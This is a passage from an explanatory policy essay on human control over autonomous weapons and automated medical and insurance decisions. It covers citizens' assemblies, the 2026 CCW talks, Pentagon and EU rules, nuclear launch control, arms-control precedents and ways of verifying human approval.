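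Even a perfect sample would show only what the public might think after 18 days of evidence and discussion. In month 8 the organisers therefore give the same ballot to 2,000 other residents, half of whom first read a short summary of the assembly's arguments. If this half is much closer to the assembly's view than the other, the arguments can persuade people who weren't there. If it isn't, parliament knows the new law may be unpopular and can consider why before voting again. Anyone else can send comments, which the organisers use to find missing arguments, not to count supporters.

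Parliament could hold a referendum instead, as Ireland did on abortion. That would show what voters want and give the result more authority than any assembly has. But a referendum usually needs a yes-or-no question, so it would not distinguish people who want better machines from people who want none. It would work best for a single principle the assembly had agreed on, such as whether a weapon may ever attack people without human approval.

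### How far the result binds parliament

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much power a process like this has. Their "Democracy Levels" run from 0 to 5 and show how much of a decision those in power have handed over. They modelled the scale partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the car. Applied to the imagined country, it looks like this:

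| Level | What it would mean for the assembly |
|---|---|
| 0 | Parliament decides without it |
| 1 | The assembly advises, and parliament uses the advice as it likes |
| 2 | The assembly's draft takes effect unless parliament changes or rejects it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The assembly's decision binds parliament, if it is lawful and feasible |
| 4 | Certain events automatically start a new binding process |
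| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

The European panel of autumn 2026 fits level 1, and so would the Joint Committee's proposed consultation unless the government promised more. A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the Facebook owner's moderation decisions, at level 4 for individual posts, although it wasn't designed to represent the public. They warn that a high level is dangerous if the process is poor, because it can bind people to a bad decision. So they would also check, among other things, whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether anyone can manipulate the process.

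Level 2 suits the imagined assembly best. At level 1, parliament could ignore the report. At level 3, 150 unelected people who can't be voted out would make law for ten million, perhaps on a 55–45 split. At level 2, parliament has to vote openly and give reasons if it departs from the draft, and voters who disagree can punish it. Level 3 would also be hard to achieve in many countries, because a parliament can repeal its own promise to obey the assembly.

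The process could take up to 15 months from the first invitation to the law, which may seem too long. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be, especially if governments invest in better ones. The autumn panel took nine weeks from its first session to its last, though it didn't have to produce a draft law. A country that already had trained facilitators and a tested way of drawing members could start sooner.

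Parliament can also keep the question open while the assembly meets. It could stop the army from dropping the requirement for human approval and let hospitals continue small trials that they can end at any time. Waiting would still lead to avoidable deaths if the excluded machines were better than people at these decisions.

### When to ask again

The conditional ballot makes the law less likely to go out of date. If driverless cars cause 25 per cent fewer deaths and injuries this year and 50 per cent fewer in three years, parliament doesn't need a new debate, because members have already said what should happen in each case. Other changes would need a response that the ballot can't supply, so the law lists them in advance:

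| Event | What follows |
|---|---|
| Independent tests show that a machine meets the required standard | The regulator allows the degree of delegation that the law attached to it |
| The machine's errors rise above the limit, or an identifiable group does worse than under human deciders | The regulator suspends it, and a new assembly reviews the rule |
| The army, a hospital or a company stops supplying its figures | Permission lapses until it resumes |
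| Too few people can still do the work without the machine | Parliament pays for training, and delegation goes no further in the meantime |
| Five years pass | A new assembly considers the whole law |

A review at a fixed date would be simpler, and nobody could argue about whether it was due. But five years is a long time to wait if a weapon kills more civilians than expected, and may be too soon if nothing has changed. Automatic reviews resemble level 4 of the scale, except that parliament can still reject the new assembly's draft. But someone has to report the event that triggers them, and an army that wants to keep its weapon has a reason to record dead civilians as fighters. The people who count the dead therefore shouldn't work for the army.

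Each review needs newly drawn members, since the old ones may want to defend what they wrote. The new members can also judge, as Xiyue recommends, whether ministers and officers stayed within the limits. They should receive the original ballots and the reasons given for them. If the first assembly banned a weapon mostly because it was inaccurate, better test results would be a good reason to reconsider. They would not be a reason to change the rule if most members had marked "at no accuracy", though the new assembly might still disagree with its predecessors.

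## What lines have been drawn so far, and can they hold when rivals draw none?

A country's own ban on a weapon doesn't bind its enemies. Governments have therefore spent more than a decade trying to agree on common limits for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 members act by consensus.

At their review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026, countries postponed deciding whether rules on "killer robots" should be legally binding. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether to make it binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to start negotiating rules at once, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more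 talks* reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

### The text the experts agreed on

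The experts can build on a text they adopted by consensus in early September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It describes autonomous weapons, affirms that people must exercise control and judgement so that attacks comply with the laws of war, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version no longer mentions ethics or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

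The definition of an autonomous weapon is still broad. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that the September version also depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A drone that can hunt tanks by itself therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even if the army using it orders crews to approve every shot.

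The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" leaves unclear whether a whole class of targets, such as any tank in the area, would count. The chair also interpreted similar words in the UN text, which he took to mean that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have picked out the group themselves. Under that reading, if they name only a class, the weapon chooses the targets.

None of this requires a person to make the decision to kill. Turkey put on record that the text does not require "constant direct human control", and Italy said that people may exercise control indirectly. A ship's captain who lets a missile-defence system fire by itself, within limits she has set, could therefore comply. An officer who sends a drone to find and attack enemy soldiers in a given area for an hour might comply too, if she has good reason to expect its attacks to stay within the laws of war.

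### Who wants a treaty, and who doesn't

In September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to call for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). At the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty, and Khaama Press, citing Reuters, puts the number at about 100.

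That vote makes a treaty look closer than it is. At least 35 of the 163 states don't belong to the CCW, and the resolution isn't binding. Support was already this wide a year earlier, when the full UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the positions several governments took at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argued that existing law covers these weapons, that each state should choose its own methods of control, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states live in "different security realities". But Austria feared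 that without common rules, each country would interpret the law differently.

Russia is right that existing law covers a great deal. It already forbids a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But it has no rule about who must choose a lawful target. People who think a person should always make that choice therefore need a new rule, though people who care only about how many civilians die may not need one.

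Singapore made a more practical objection. It shares the hope for binding rules, but said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out. The consensus rule prevents such a treaty by giving those states a veto. They can also use the veto on procedural matters, without discussing weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes how states at past meetings refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked observers from taking part. In November, procedural disputes stopped members from formally reviewing the convention.

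Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate, since a majority can decide there. This has worked before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. But Russia never joined, and the United States signed the treaty without ratifying it. South Africa, which wants negotiations on autonomous weapons, opposes moving them out of the CCW because it fears rival sets of talks would deepen divisions.

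### American rules and nuclear launch

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a loose standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not reserve any decision for humans. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. The directive exempts some systems, such as those that defend a ship or base against sudden attack while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. Officials are most likely to want a waiver during a war, when soldiers also have the least time to check what a weapon is doing.

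The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the 2027 defence bill would write into law rules on people's ability to intervene and on record-keeping, and would forbid AI to decide to launch nuclear weapons. Only the nuclear clause reserves a decision for humans. An operator who can intervene may not have time to, although an inquiry could at least use good records to find out how long she had. The committee's text has no legal force by itself. The House and Senate have to agree on a common version, and provisions often disappear at that stage.

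Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear launches than over drones. One reason may be that leaders don't want to hand their most important decision to anyone else, human or machine. In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement isn't a treaty, and no inspectors check whether either country keeps to it.

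It also covers only the decision itself. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would not begin with so few. If software had replaced Petrov and passed the alarm on as genuine, the Soviet leader would still have made the final decision, but with false information and only minutes to act. The United States, Britain and France went further in a 2022 statement, promising human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

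All three nevertheless voted against a December 2025 General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia also voted against it, but China did not. The demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal the nuclear powers dislike other states pressing on them. A vote against the resolution is therefore weak evidence that a government plans to delegate launch decisions to AI.

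### Rules for hospitals and insurers

Civilian law also reserves some decisions for humans. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would almost certainly cover a program's decision, made without human involvement, about who gets the last intensive-care bed. But the right doesn't apply if the person has explicitly consented, if a contract requires the automated decision, or if a national law allows it with suitable safeguards.

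The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, because a hospital could have a doctor approve whatever the program chose. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay loans. The court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. By the same reasoning, a program's ranking of patients might count as an automated decision even if a doctor approves it.

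Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires only human oversight. Companies that make high-risk systems must design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The law also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

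These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, lawmakers postponed them until December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as sorting emergency patients, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

California passed a clearer rule in 2024. A health insurer may not use AI to deny, delay or change care on the ground that a patient doesn't need it. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor treating her. AI may still approve care by itself, so the law requires a person only where a mistake would leave the patient worse off. But it sets no minimum time for the review, so a doctor could comply with a hurried one. The law would not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California, because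 federal law governs his kind of plan.

| Rule | Does it make a decision human-only? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CCW experts' text | No, it requires control and judgement, which may be indirect | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, it requires "appropriate" judgement | Binds the Pentagon, which can waive or rewrite it |
| Senate committee's text | Only for nuclear launch | None unless it becomes law |
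| Biden–Xi statement | Yes, for the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| EU data protection, Article 22 | Partly, since people can refuse a fully automated decision, with exceptions | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, it requires oversight | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's 2024 law | Yes, for denying, delaying or changing care | Binding |

An insurer that obeys California's law has little reason to fear that a competitor will gain by breaking it, because the state can punish either company, but two hostile armies have no regulator that can punish both.

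### Blinding lasers and landmines

Armies have kept to some limits anyway. In 1995 CCW members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was already offering a portable one for sale, and the United States had been developing others. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

The ban on blinding lasers took little away from armies. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Armies also kept the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, because the ban covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. A test based on design would work badly for autonomous weapons, because a company could say that it had designed its drone for a human operator and included the autonomous mode as a backup. The experts' test, based on what a weapon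 can do, avoids this problem, but it covers far more weapons that armies want to keep.

Anti-personnel landmines are cheap and help a small army defend a long border. CCW members could agree only on partial limits in 1996, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a full ban outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban in Ottawa, and its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban may have influenced even some countries that stayed out. American forces used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

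Then members that bordered Russia began to leave. Russia had laid mines across Ukraine, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland concluded that they needed mines too. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war, although the treaty doesn't allow that. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* mentions withdrawals from humanitarian disarmament treaties as part of the background to that year's UN debate on military AI. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so a rival's conduct doesn't determine what a country has to do.

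Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a ban is more likely to survive if armies have other ways to do the same job. Like mines, autonomous attack drones are hard to replace, because they are cheap, help a smaller army and keep working when the enemy jams the radio. A ban on all of them would probably come under the same strain as the ban on mines. A narrower ban, for instance on letting machines choose human targets in towns, would restrict armies less and might last longer.

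### How to tell whether a person chose

Anyone who digs up a landmine can see that its owner has broken the ban, but a drone's hardware seldom shows whether an operator must approve its attacks. A technician could also change the software after the inspectors leave. The drones from Zaporizhzhia were unusually easy cases because they had no antennas. Finding antennas would not have shown that anyone was using them.

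Inspectors can learn more from records of attacks than from the weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the data the operator saw and the order she gave. The army would compute a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record, and give only the code to an international body. The details could stay secret until somebody had reason to question an attack.

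The body could also open a random sample of the records. If it opened 5 per cent of them, and an army had carried out 100 attacks without an operator's approval, the chance of missing all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). But a single unapproved attack would have a 95 per cent chance of being missed. An army could also forge an approval before depositing the code, or leave an attack out of the records. Investigators could look for missing attacks by comparing the records with craters and wreckage, but few armies at war would let them.

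Limits on targets would make some violations easier to detect. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest (Anews). If autonomous weapons may target only tanks, ships and incoming missiles, investigators who recover a drone can check whether its software recognises people. They would still have to rule out that a pilot chose the victims, and software that recognises people to avoid them might look much like software that targets them.

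States can also make a commitment conditional on what others do. Many governments that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas, reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. Germany and Britain both had large stocks in the Second World War but didn't use gas against each other on the battlefield, probably partly because they feared retaliation.

A promise to match a rival's restraint works only if states can recognise a violation, and a gas attack is easier to recognise than a weapon used without human approval. Suppose a state promises to keep human approval until its rival drops it, and each year has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the rival has done so. Even if the rival never cheats, the promise has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.95 to the tenth power). If the state waits until two independent investigations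 both find a violation, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the yearly risk falls to 0.25 per cent and the chance of lasting ten years rises to about 98 per cent. But the state will also miss more real violations, because if each investigation would detect 80 per cent of them, both would detect only 64 per cent.

### Holding back alone

The argument against unilateral restraint is that the careful side may lose. If one army needs a working radio link for every attack and the other doesn't, jamming hurts only the first. Its soldiers die, and its civilians may end up living under an enemy that respects no limits. Restraint would then have failed the people it was meant to protect. A government may also doubt that its example will influence a rival who sees a chance to win.

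This is a strong argument against giving up a weapon that could decide a war, but a weaker one against limits that leave the army most of the weapon's advantage. With last-mile guidance, requiring a pilot to choose the target weakens an army much less than requiring her to steer the drone until it hits. The disadvantage grows where jamming covers the whole area, but a government could limit its promise to places where the link usually works. It can also forbid its police to use autonomous weapons against its own people, since that gives no foreign army an advantage. The argument doesn't apply to hospitals, because no enemy gains if a doctor chooses who gets a bed.

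In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A treaty banning them followed in 1972, which suggests that one country's restraint can help to produce an agreement. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme after signing it. The United States could take that risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Similar restraint would be riskier for a small country whose main defence is cheap drones.

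A government could try to get the benefits of both policies by developing autonomous weapons, training soldiers to use them and leaving the autonomous mode off. It could then respond quickly if a rival went first. But the rival would see weapons that were ready to act alone, and might reasonably prepare its own. This policy makes most sense for a country that can let outsiders examine its records to confirm that it has kept the mode off.

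### Keeping a national decision alive

A country that sets a limit still has to notice when the reasons for it change, and one way to do that is to give the limit an expiry date. Since 1689, English and later British parliaments have had to keep renewing the legal basis for a peacetime standing army, now by passing a new act every five years. The renewal has become routine, but it guarantees members a regular chance to change military law.

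If a permission to delegate life-or-death decisions to machines expires while parliament is deadlocked, people take the decisions back. If a ban expires during a deadlock, machines may start making them without anyone voting for it. A parliament that fears hasty delegation should therefore put the expiry date on the permission, while one more worried about losing lives by excluding an accurate machine has a reason to put it on the ban.

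To decide well at renewal, members need to know what has gone wrong. A register of deaths would not be enough, because many dangerous errors do no harm. If a weapon wrongly selects 100 civilians and its operators or luck save 98 of them, the register would include only two of the 100 errors. NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses in American aviation since 1976. Pilots have a reason to report unintended mistakes, because they can usually avoid a penalty if they do so promptly. An army could offer its officers the same protection and publish the totals, while a parliamentary committee examined the secret details.

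Governments can enforce other conditions through purchasing. Some useful terms for a contract would be:

- The supplier treats any update that raises the degree of delegation as a new product, which needs fresh approval.
- The buyer can return to the previous version of the software.
- The price includes the staff needed to review the machine's output, so that officials see the full cost before they sign.
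- The machine records how long each reviewer had a case on screen before approving it.

Under the first of these terms, the manager who wanted to let the targeting software act unless an analyst objected would have needed permission. But such terms cover only what the government buys. Soldiers in Ukraine assemble and modify many drones themselves, in workshops that no purchasing office supervises, so an army also needs a rule against changing, in the field, how much a weapon may do without human approval.

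If a weapon is banned because it is inaccurate, better test results can undermine the ban. But a weapon can also become less accurate if nobody changes it. If the enemy learns to disguise its vehicles as ambulances, last year's test results no longer justify allowing the weapon.

A rival's conduct is harder to judge, because the army that wants fewer limits usually also supplies the intelligence about the rival. Parliament could let the army drop human approval for 90 days once the army presents evidence that the enemy has dropped it, and require a vote for any longer period. Such deadlines can fail. An American law of 1973 gives presidents 60 days to get Congress's approval for military action, but in 2011 Barack Obama continued operations over Libya past the limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities".

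A technical lock would leave less room for argument. The autonomous mode could require a digital key that expires after 90 days, and an office that answers to parliament could issue a new one only after a vote. Commanders would object that the lock might fail during a battle, and engineers with enough time could probably remove it. But someone would have to deliberately order its removal and could later have to explain that decision.
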